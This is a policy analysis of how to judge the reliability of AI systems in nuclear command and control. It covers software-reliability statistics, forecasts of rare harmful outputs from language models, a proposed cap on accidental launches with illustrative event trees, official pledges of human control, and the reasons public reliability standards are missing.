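Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system that engineers tested, fixing faults after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up first, so later repairs remove rarer ones and improve reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault of unknown severity, and only another long period of running the software can give confidence that it hasn't.

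Many industries respond by certifying the development process as well as the product. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, though its writers recognise how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. A good process is weak evidence about any one product. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a method succeed ten times without failure should still allow a 1 in 12 chance that it fails next time.

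### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

One newer method uses a small test to forecast rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. A question that almost always draws a safe reply may still have a small chance of drawing a dangerous one. The highest of these chances rose in a regular pattern as the number of questions grew, so the researchers could extrapolate beyond their test set.

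Forecasts of misuse that used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider set of trials, about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method extrapolated to at most a thousand times the size of the test set, and it assumes that later questions come from the same source as the earlier ones.

The forecast could help screen a language model that drafts intelligence summaries. It could not settle whether a system meets a limit of 1 in 10 million, because with an error of a factor of ten in either direction, the true rate could be above or below the limit. An opponent who changed tactics would also invalidate the assumption about where the questions come from.

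### A numerical cap on accidental launches

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) proposed an alternative to direct testing. They want nuclear-armed states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year, and then estimate whether each command system stays below it. They do not think keeping a human in the loop is enough.

The method comes from civil nuclear power. American regulators once relied mainly on prescribed safety features, such as backup cooling, without estimating how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which maps the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates the chance of each. Regulators used it more widely after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They also began to write some rules that specify a required result rather than a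 design. The regulator's example is a requirement that a skydiver's parachute open above 5,000 feet, by whatever mechanism the designer chooses.

Saltini and Pan cite a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. With 400 reactors running, that would permit about one such release every 2,500 years. They write that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had defined this benchmark by 1986, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) describes it as a guideline that the 1986 policy proposed for further study. Its staff later concluded that they could not develop the guideline in that form, and the agency turned to related measures. The precedent therefore supports the method more than the particular number. Civil regulators needed years to decide what a "large release" was, and governments would have to define an "accidental launch"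 just as carefully.

Saltini and Pan present the cap as a measurable version of a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. But an AI system could meet one and fail the other. If the risk today were 1 in 10,000 a year, a system that halved it would meet the goal but leave the risk at 500 times the cap. If the risk today were 1 in a billion, a system could multiply it by fifty and stay within the cap. Governments would need both tests, and checking that AI does not increase the risk requires an estimate of today's risk.

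### An event tree

In probabilistic risk assessment, an event tree starts with a single failure and traces what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Saltini and Pan sketch a tree that begins when an AI system hallucinates threat data. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may check the original source. If neither happens, the false threat becomes the basis for strike recommendations. Saltini and Pan give no probabilities, so the figures below are invented.

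1. The AI produces 0.1 false threat reports a year, or one every ten years.
2. Automatic checks miss 1 in 100 of them.
3. Operators miss 1 in 10 of those that remain.
4. Leaders act on 1 in 100 of the reports that reach them.

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one accidental launch in a million years. This rate is ten times the cap, even though every safeguard works most of the time. It also covers only one kind of starting event, while the cap applies to the total for all kinds.

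In this tree, the sequence would just meet the cap if the AI produced a tenth as many false reports, or if another independent check caught nine out of ten of them. If operators then came to trust the system and missed half of the false reports, the frequency would rise to 5 in a million a year, exceeding the cap again.

The main advantage of the tree is that it replaces a test that would take 30 million years with several smaller ones. By the 3/n rule, if the automatic checks caught all of 300 false reports, that would support the 1 in 100 figure, and 30 exercises without an operator error would support the 1 in 10 figure. But the smaller tests can replace the long one only if it is valid to multiply the probabilities.

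### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance that a safeguard fails after the earlier ones have failed. An operator's ordinary error rate is the wrong figure, because the false reports that get past an automatic check are likely to be the most convincing.

The table keeps the automatic checks at 1 miss in 100 and changes how the later safeguards perform on the reports that get through.

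| What happens to a report that fools the automatic checks | Calculation | Accidental launches a year | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators and leaders judge it as well as any other report | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in a million | 10 |
| It fools half of the operators | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 | 5 in a million | 50 |
| It always fools the operators | 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
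| It always fools the operators, and leaders always act on it | 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 × 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |

The last row is extreme, but it is consistent with operators who miss only 1 in 10 false reports overall and leaders who act on only 1 in 100. Testing each safeguard separately could not distinguish the last row from the first. A common-cause failure, such as a corrupted data feed that supplies both the automatic check and the operators' screens, would move the result towards the bottom of the table.

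A political crisis can also link the branches. Suppose that during a crisis, false reports become ten times as frequent, operators miss half of those that pass the checks, and leaders act on 1 in 10 of those the operators miss. The rate during the crisis is then 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 in 10,000 a year. One month at that rate carries about 40 times the risk shown for a whole year in the first row of the table.

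Testing for such links runs into the original problem that very rare failures take too long to observe. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, engineers could run them for 100 years, probably never see a joint failure, and might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Experiments can reveal a strong link between safeguards, but they cannot rule out a weak one, and a weak link is enough to push the failure rate above a very strict limit.

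### Objections to the number

Saltini and Pan concede that risk assessment handles human, organisational and cultural factors poorly. This is a serious weakness in a tree where two of the four branches represent people. Shanahan adds that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises are crucial but insufficient. Saltini and Pan reply that civil regulators faced the same difficulty and kept some prescribed rules, along with defence in depth, which means layering safeguards that are very unlikely to fail at the same time. Their answer is reasonable, but it means the number cannot be the only test.

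Deliberate attacks are harder to include, because a hostile government can study the safeguards and attack them together. Zhao wants a separate security argument to cover such attacks. Saltini and Pan list cyberattack among the dangers of AI but do not explain how to assign it a probability in a tree. Analysts could instead assume that an opponent can cause a false report at will, and calculate the chance that the report leads to a launch. Using the figures above that assume independence, that chance would be 1 in 100,000 for each false report. If the opponent could also corrupt the automatic checks, it would be 1 in 1,000.

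Critics of false precision can also cite Ashton Carter's objection that no single probability can describe a command system in a nuclear war. Some safety engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect go further, and regard probabilities for design faults as a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a calculation is useful if it shows that the grounds for confidence are weak. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. For a nuclear event tree, an honest result would be a range, which might well run from far below the cap to far above it.

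The last objection is that no probability of accidental nuclear war is acceptable. If such a war killed 100 million people, a risk of 1 in 10 million a year would mean an average of ten deaths a year. Many people would object to comparing that risk with ordinary hazards that kill more people, because an average does not capture the loss of whole societies. Saltini and Pan accept that even the lowest achievable risk might be too high, or that nobody may be able to estimate it with confidence. They argue that the work would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate and, without a threshold, offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

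That reply is a better defense of the research than of the treaty. A government can use a rough tree to find weaknesses in its own system, even if the final number is unreliable. An agreement between rivals needs something that each can check. Saltini and Pan object that rules about particular kinds of AI would be very hard to verify, but a probability calculated from secret error rates would be no easier to verify.

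### Evidence that does not depend on a tiny failure rate

Other proposals would require less than a numerical guarantee. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for a standard assessment that Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two Pentagon policy offices would write together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. Testers would measure how often a model invents information on data similar to what it would handle in service. They would also watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure.

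Those operator tests could provide the figure most needed for an event tree. Suppose testers staged 300 false reports of the kind that get past automatic checks, and operators missed 30. The miss rate would be about 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 7 to 14 per cent. Nobody could test a president 300 times, so the figure for the leaders' branch would remain a guess. The memo sets no maximum error rate, so it is unclear what test result should keep a system from entering service.

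The memo also calls for red-teaming, in which a skilled team attacks the system and its operators. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which uses the hardest and most suspicious cases, from testing to estimate a failure rate, which uses cases in the proportions that users will meet. Red-teaming is the first kind. If the team fools the model in an afternoon, that is strong evidence against the model. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from six months of finding nothing, though that result does suggest how much effort an opponent would need.

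Fail-safe reviews cover the whole system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic assessments of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Reviewers could notice what a fault tree leaves out, such as a test computer connected to a live warning display. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may undermine earlier reviews' assumptions that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. A review goes out of date when someone changes a model, so certain changes should automatically trigger a new review. The Arms Control Association also wants independent audits and regular reports from military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations.

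In a February 2025 policy brief, Saltini proposes judging each use by three factors: the properties of the model, its role in or near the nuclear system, and the human control and backup around it. The threshold is that a failure of AI "should never result in catastrophic consequences". This wording is stricter than the cap of 1 in 10 million that Saltini had proposed with Pan two months earlier, and no test could prove that a system literally meets it. Engineers could still apply it as a design rule by assuming that the AI gives the worst possible output at the worst possible time, then checking whether the remaining safeguards would stop a launch on their own. The result would not depend on an estimate of how often the AI fails.

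The same reasoning favours AI whose outputs people can verify. Saltini finds AI most useful in narrow functions with oversight and backup built in. In missile warning, a model could mark the infrared frames in which it detects a rocket plume so that an officer can check them directly. The officer could not check a model's estimate of the probability that an opponent intends to attack in the same way.

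Verification does not help with a missed missile. Designers could address this by keeping the existing alerts and letting the AI add alerts but never remove them. Its misses would then do no harm unless automation bias led officers to neglect the older displays, though its false alarms would still take up their time. A filter that deletes suspected false tracks cannot have this protection, so its developers would need evidence from thousands of real launches that it does not delete missiles.

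## Is the link to high-level decisions left unanalysed, and why?

Nobody can judge whether an AI system is reliable enough without knowing which decision its output will affect, and how. The work of tracing these effects seems to have barely begun. In February 2025, participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop said they knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to bring AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that "few studies offer a comprehensive assessment" of all the systems and networks that influence nuclear decisions.

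The workshop's organisers describe the gap in three ways that differ in strength. One passage says that no process was in place "at least to the attendees", another that there is "no known" agreed American guidance, and a third that there is "no existing government guidance" at all. An unclassified one-day meeting of 30 people can support the first claim but not the third, because anyone there who had read classified rules could not have discussed them.

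### What seven analyses contain

To test the claim, the table compares seven documents that analysts published between June 2025 and January 2026. Five are the workshop summary, Shanahan's article, Hays's study, Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, and the SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. The other two are primers from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, one by Saltini and colleagues and one by Mishra and Reiner. For each document, the second column gives the nearest thing to a definition, and the third gives the nearest thing to a measure.

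| Document | Meaning of reliability | Measure | Decision named | Path to that decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Lists hallucination and distribution shift as "reliability issues" | Calls for metrics but sets none | The president's choice among options | Partly traced, through the wording of a display |
| Shanahan | An "absolute" standard | None | Nuclear use, and the advice behind it | Traced in general terms, from adjacent systems |
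| Hays | Part of nuclear surety, with no margin for error | Three tiers of risk, without numbers | Whether to wake the president; which response to choose | Largely traced, in a first-strike scenario |
| Lin | Easier to assess where there is a known truth | Six conditions with no common scale | A leader's response to a recommendation | Partly traced, through the 1979 false alarm |
| Su and colleagues | A concern listed beside accuracy and vulnerability | Calls for testing standards | Nuclear use, including a judgement about an incoming missile | Partly traced, through a South Asian crisis |
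| Saltini and colleagues | "Zero downtime" during modernisation | Two independent sensor systems must agree | How leaders respond to a reported launch | Largely traced, from sensor to command centre |
| Mishra and Reiner | Close to predictability | None, though they mention confidence intervals | Presidential decision-making, in general | Briefly traced, as far as NORAD's operators |

This small sample was chosen for the documents' prominence in the debate, and most of them concentrate on the United States. They are also not fully independent of one another. The Federation of American Scientists published two of them, Mishra and Reiner co-wrote both primers, and Hays cites at least four of the others.

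Even so, "unanalysed" is too strong a word for this sample. All seven documents connect AI with decisions by a head of state or their advisers, and several examine the connection in some detail.

Saltini and colleagues describe a simplified chain in which sensors report a launch, decision-support software combines the report with other intelligence, and targeting software uses the result to re-rank possible targets. They do not point out that one false detection could change both the assessment the president hears and the list of responses planners offer, so the two would appear consistent.

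Hays traces the longest path, following an imagined crisis in Europe through the emergency conferences and the president's choice to the crews who would carry out the order. Hackers have spent months probing the American command network and trying to poison the data that train its AI. Russia disperses its mobile missiles, American satellites register ambiguous heat signatures, and a radar in Alaska picks up unusual reflections, but nobody has launched anything. Hays considers at several points what AI might add. Clearer warning data, for example, could leave time for a longer conference with more people. The scenario shows which later steps a mistake would affect, but it contains no error rates, so it doesn't show how likely that is.

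Hays also asks how much weight to give data from the cheaper satellites that the Pentagon is now adding in large numbers, which lack nuclear certification. A reliability standard would have to answer that question. A detection by the certified infrared satellites might be enough on its own to wake the president. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the certified satellites produce one false alert in ten years and the cheaper ones produce ten a year. If either kind could wake the president, there would be about ten false calls a year, and the president might soon stop taking the calls seriously. If officers always waited for the certified satellites to agree, the cheaper ones would not make the warning any faster.

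The most specific example of a time limit comes from South Asia. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition, at Pakistani bases. One strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. They think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster.

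They do not address how accurate such a system would have to be, but a rough calculation shows why accuracy matters. If a classifier mislabelled 1 conventional missile in 100 as nuclear, and its errors were independent, it would have about an 18 per cent chance of mislabelling at least one in a salvo of 20 conventional missiles. Hardly anyone could check its classifications in the half a minute available.

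The workshop's background papers follow an output only as far as the person who reads it. Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the Federation's Global Risk Program, compares a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Both could be based on the same satellite image, and a test that scored only whether the model had recognised a fuel truck would rate them the same.

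The documents are much weaker on the standard that AI should meet. Lin's conditions and Hays's tiers can be used to rank uses of AI against each other, but neither sets a point at which a use becomes acceptable. The 13-term glossary in Mishra and Reiner's primer does not include reliability.

Work outside the sample fills part of this gap. Saltini and Pan's event tree, and the older estimates by Wallace and colleagues and by Barrett and colleagues, show that analysts can quantify the link between a false alarm and a leader's decision. But it is hard to find a public study that starts with the measured errors of a particular AI tool and traces their effects through to a president's decision.

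### What governments have promised

Official texts are shorter than the analyses and more uniform. The table compares four that American officials and their allies often cite.

| Text | What it asks for | Does it reach the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, through the word "informing" |
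| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not explicitly |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards | Hardly, since the safeguards it names concern weapons and orders |
| Strategic Command's posture statement, March 2025 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, through the word "informing" |

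Three of these commitments concern human involvement, but none of them limits how often the information given to that person may be wrong. All three would be met even if it were wrong every day.

Section 1638 comes closest to a performance requirement, because AI that weakened a safeguard would breach the policy even with people in charge. But Congress named only three ways this might happen: through the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the loss of human action in carrying out the president's decisions. All three concern orders or weapons, so a model could give the president a false report of an attack without weakening any of the safeguards named. The section also sets no baseline and doesn't specify how much worse a safeguard would have to become before AI had "compromised" it.

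The word "informing" in the 2022 paper and the posture statement could be much more demanding. Shanahan points out that the 2022 paper does not mention AI, so the commitment would apply to any kind of automation. Lin describes a chain in which software processes the satellite and radar data, assesses them, and gives the leader a confident recommendation, with no other person involved. Lin argues that this would technically satisfy promises to keep a human in the loop or in political control.

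That is true of the Biden–Xi statement, and of a British promise to maintain "human political control" over nuclear weapons. It is less clearly true of the American wording. Deciding whether sensor data show an attack is surely critical to informing the president, so a literal reading would require a person at that step too. Lin notes that nobody has settled whether "the loop" includes assessing early warning. Su and colleagues likewise conclude that governments in general have not said which of these critical actions must be left to humans.

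Governments have also removed such language after proposing it. An early draft of the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy included the commitment to human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions. The version published in 2023 does not mention nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons had privately objected that a promise of human control might make a human decision to use the weapons look legitimate. The commitment returned in a more general form in September 2024, when France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul.

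Some states without nuclear weapons have described the problem more broadly than the nuclear powers. In an April 2025 working paper for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Stockholm Initiative, a group that promotes disarmament, warned of misinterpretation caused by design flaws, biased data and the interaction of AI with regional conflicts. These concerns are about whether the software works as well as who is in charge of it. They would still need definitions and limits before anyone could test a system against them.

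### Secrecy, complexity and ambiguity

Secrecy is the obvious explanation for why so much writing about reliability has produced so few requirements, and there is direct evidence for it. Hays notes that the Pentagon's directives and instructions for certifying NC3 systems are classified, as is official information about alert levels. Outsiders therefore cannot find out whether the certification rules already cover trained models.

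Secrecy is a good explanation for the missing figures, such as a working sensor's false-alarm rate, but not for the missing definitions. A government could say what it would count as a missed attack without revealing anything about its radars.

The size of the network is another obstacle. Because NC3 includes more than 200 programmes, the workshop's participants discussed only the ones they considered most dangerous. Shanahan adds that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that even the fullest official descriptions leave out the conventional sensors and networks that feed them. A network of 250 systems would have 31,125 possible pairs, and an error might pass between any two that exchange data.

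The network is hard to understand, even for those who run it. General Hyten of Strategic Command admitted that he could not "effectively explain" its success. He was talking about communications that had worked, so his remark is not evidence of poor warning. But if the responsible commander could not explain why the existing network succeeded, it will be hard for anyone to predict how it would behave with AI in several of its parts.

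Complexity is a good reason for not having a complete map, but a weaker one for not having worked through a single path, since the main American route from a satellite to the president has only a few steps, most of them public. Wolfsthal suggests starting instead with the few uses that almost every informed observer would consider unacceptable or unknowable. That would leave fewer systems to study, but it would miss a harmless-looking tool whose output ends up in a nuclear assessment.

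Governments also keep their launch policies vague on purpose. Hays writes that an American president could respond to an attack by launching once the warning is confirmed, after the first warheads explode, or after the whole attack is over. The United States does not say which of these its plans favour, because officials believe that an uncertain opponent is easier to deter.

This ambiguity makes it impossible to set one public requirement for warning software. Saltini and Pan propose a cap of one accidental launch in 10 million years. If a president who was willing to launch on warning would act on half of all confirmed false warnings, those warnings would have to be rarer than one in 5 million years to meet the cap. A president who always waited for explosions before launching could tolerate far more of them, because a false missile track would not be enough to cause a launch. The strict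 requirement would then apply to the sensors that detect nuclear explosions, which Hays considers a potential weak link because their modernisation has fallen behind.

Vague terms add to the difficulty. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a response that comes after the first explosions. Su and colleagues explain that American departments tend to use it for a launch before any warhead has exploded, based on warnings from several independent sensors. Su and colleagues call that usage misleading. One reader could therefore take a requirement written for "launch under attack" to mean that the software has a few minutes, while another could take it to mean that explosions have already confirmed the software's warning.

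Outsiders can still work out what each policy would require of the software without knowing which policy the president would follow.

### Where attention goes

Much of the political effort has aimed to keep computers out of the launch decision. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended affirming that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In 2023 members of Congress introduced bills to stop the government from funding the launch of a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Popular culture may have helped set these priorities. Hays writes that films such as *WarGames* and *The Terminator* shape how many policymakers think of nuclear command, and that President Reagan reportedly questioned his advisers about computer vulnerabilities after watching *WarGames*.

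Starting with launch authority is also practical. Shanahan observes that the danger of automating it is well understood and relatively easy to prohibit, while the other risks are "more subtle and systemic". A government that never planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons gives up little by promising not to. To keep a promise about the accuracy of intelligence summaries, it would have to run tests, keep records and perhaps withdraw software that officers like using.

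This explains the official pledges better than it explains the research. All seven documents in the first table discuss uses of AI other than launching weapons, and two of them are introductions to the support systems. Researchers had noticed the problem, so something else must explain why they did not set a standard.

One possible reason is that few people know both nuclear command and AI. Wolfsthal and his colleague Oliver Stephenson write that the two communities are small, and that each depends on technical knowledge that senior officials may not have time to acquire. The published work is consistent with this explanation. Engineers such as Littlewood and Strigini define failure precisely but write about software in general. Nuclear specialists write about presidents and warning systems but seldom use the engineers' methods. Saltini and Pan, who took their approach from civil nuclear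 power, are an exception.

The division exists inside government as well. Hays reports that the head of Strategic Command leads the NC3 enterprise but that too many responsibilities remain with other organisations. A finding that reaches the president may have passed through an intelligence agency and the White House staff. An office that certifies a satellite may have no duty to check how another organisation's language model summarises the satellite's data.

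Su and colleagues describe a common concern about the shortage of data from real nuclear crises. This shortage explains the lack of measures for judging intent better than it explains the lack of measures for detecting missiles. They also write that the shortage "compels reliance on large language models". That does not follow, because language models have no more data on nuclear wars than other programs do, and designers could instead use simulations, fixed rules or no AI at all.

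It may also be too early to analyse the link. Workshop participants said that much of the American network is not modern enough to run AI in operations, which would leave few systems to evaluate. They did not regard this as a reason to wait, because modernisation was at an early stage and officials could still write reliability requirements into the design. That is usually easier than adding them to equipment already in service.

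### A word with too many meanings

The word "reliability" itself hides the problem, because people who use it can appear to agree while asking for different things.

American doctrine, as Shanahan quotes it, calls for warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring". Since these qualities are listed separately, a warning can evidently be reliable without being accurate or timely. Mishra and Reiner recommend expert systems for nuclear use because the same input always produces the same output, and they mention reliability together with predictability. Wolfsthal and Stephenson use "reliability" to cover hallucination and poor performance on unfamiliar data, but list deception by an opponent separately.

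A congressional committee that asks whether a new warning model is reliable could get conflicting answers that are all correct. The manufacturer could say yes because the model never crashes, the test office could say yes because its outputs are consistent, and a security team could say no because someone could fool it in an afternoon. The committee would learn more by asking how often the model produces false warnings of an attack.

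Unlike secrecy and complexity, this explanation accounts for the lack of definitions in unclassified documents that could have included them. But the vagueness may be as much an effect as a cause, since people who have never had to accept or reject a particular system have had little need to decide what the word means. Wolfsthal has noticed something similar in discussions of AI and nuclear weapons, which he calls "theological" when they stay general and more constructive once people turn to specific uses.

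### Might the analysis exist in secret?

Governments could reply, with some support, that they have done this work and cannot publish it. The classified certification rules must contain some requirements. The British Ministry of Defence told the House of Lords in February 2025 that research to "identify, understand, and mitigate" the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. The United States has also carried out a fail-safe review of its nuclear systems, which Su and colleagues date to 2022. The public record therefore shows only a gap in public analysis, and Shanahan and the workshop's participants could not have shown more.

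But secrecy doesn't show that good analysis exists either. Before June 1980, officers with full access to NORAD's equipment kept no records of how often it sent false information, the most basic measure of its reliability. In 2025 Shanahan, a former insider, still thought senior leaders needed to start detailed studies "now".

A more serious objection is that publishing the analysis could help an enemy. If the enemy knew that a filter discarded objects below a certain speed, or that a model did badly when one radar was jammed, it could plan an attack around the weakness. It could do the same if it knew how many minutes officers spend checking an alarm.

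That is a good reason to withhold the thresholds inside the software and the results of tests against deception, but a much weaker reason to withhold the definition of an error or the maximum error rate a government will accept. The Department of Defense already publishes its limit of one in a billion for accidental detonation in normal conditions, and this does not help anyone defeat a warhead's safety devices. A limit on missed attacks is more sensitive because it concerns the chance that an attack goes undetected. Still, an enemy would find little encouragement in learning that the United States tolerated one miss in 1,000.

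Silence also carries a risk. Workshop participants worried that governments might believe a rival had connected its warning system directly to its missiles. A government that believed this could prepare to strike first in a crisis or automate its own forces. Lin doubts that any treaty on military AI could be verified, since inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code. Published standards would be unverifiable for the same reason, but they would still give allies, legislators and outside engineers something specific to question.

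### What outsiders could study

The workshop's organisers believe that much of the conceptual work "can be done outside the confines of classification".

Researchers could test Wolfsthal's two displays in an experiment. They could give retired officers and other volunteers the same satellite evidence, show half of them the green box and half the red one, and ask whether they would recommend a higher alert. If 30 per cent of the green-box group and 40 per cent of the red-box group said yes, the wording alone would have changed one recommendation in ten. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large would require about 710 people, probably more retired missile-warning officers than the researchers could recruit. They could run the main study with the public and a smaller one with officers to see whether the effect was in the same direction. Workshop participants broadly agreed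 that more psychological research of this sort was needed.

Another study could follow a single invented finding along the public American sequence. Analysts would give real language models and human editors an image report with a stated confidence level, have each pass on a shorter version, and record when the confidence level was dropped and what the last reader believed. Repeating this a few hundred times would produce an error rate for the whole chain, which testing each model separately would not. The result would apply only to the tools and people in the experiment, but it would show whether the loss of uncertainty is common or rare.

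Shanahan wants governments to map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely influences to the most dangerous. Outsiders could start a rough version using budgets, testimony and calls for prototypes. For each system, they would record who receives its output, whether the output carries a label and a confidence score, and whether it can pass automatically to another system. The map would have large gaps and would cover the United States far better than Russia or China. It might be most useful as a list of connections for legislators to ask about in closed hearings.

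Analysts would still need official access to answer some questions. Only governments know how often their sensors and models fail in service and can test the software on archives of real warning data. Only a small circle of people can learn which launch policy the war plans are based on. Even with access to every document, analysts would have to guess how a particular president, woken at night and given a few minutes, would respond to a warning of an attack with 90 per cent confidence.
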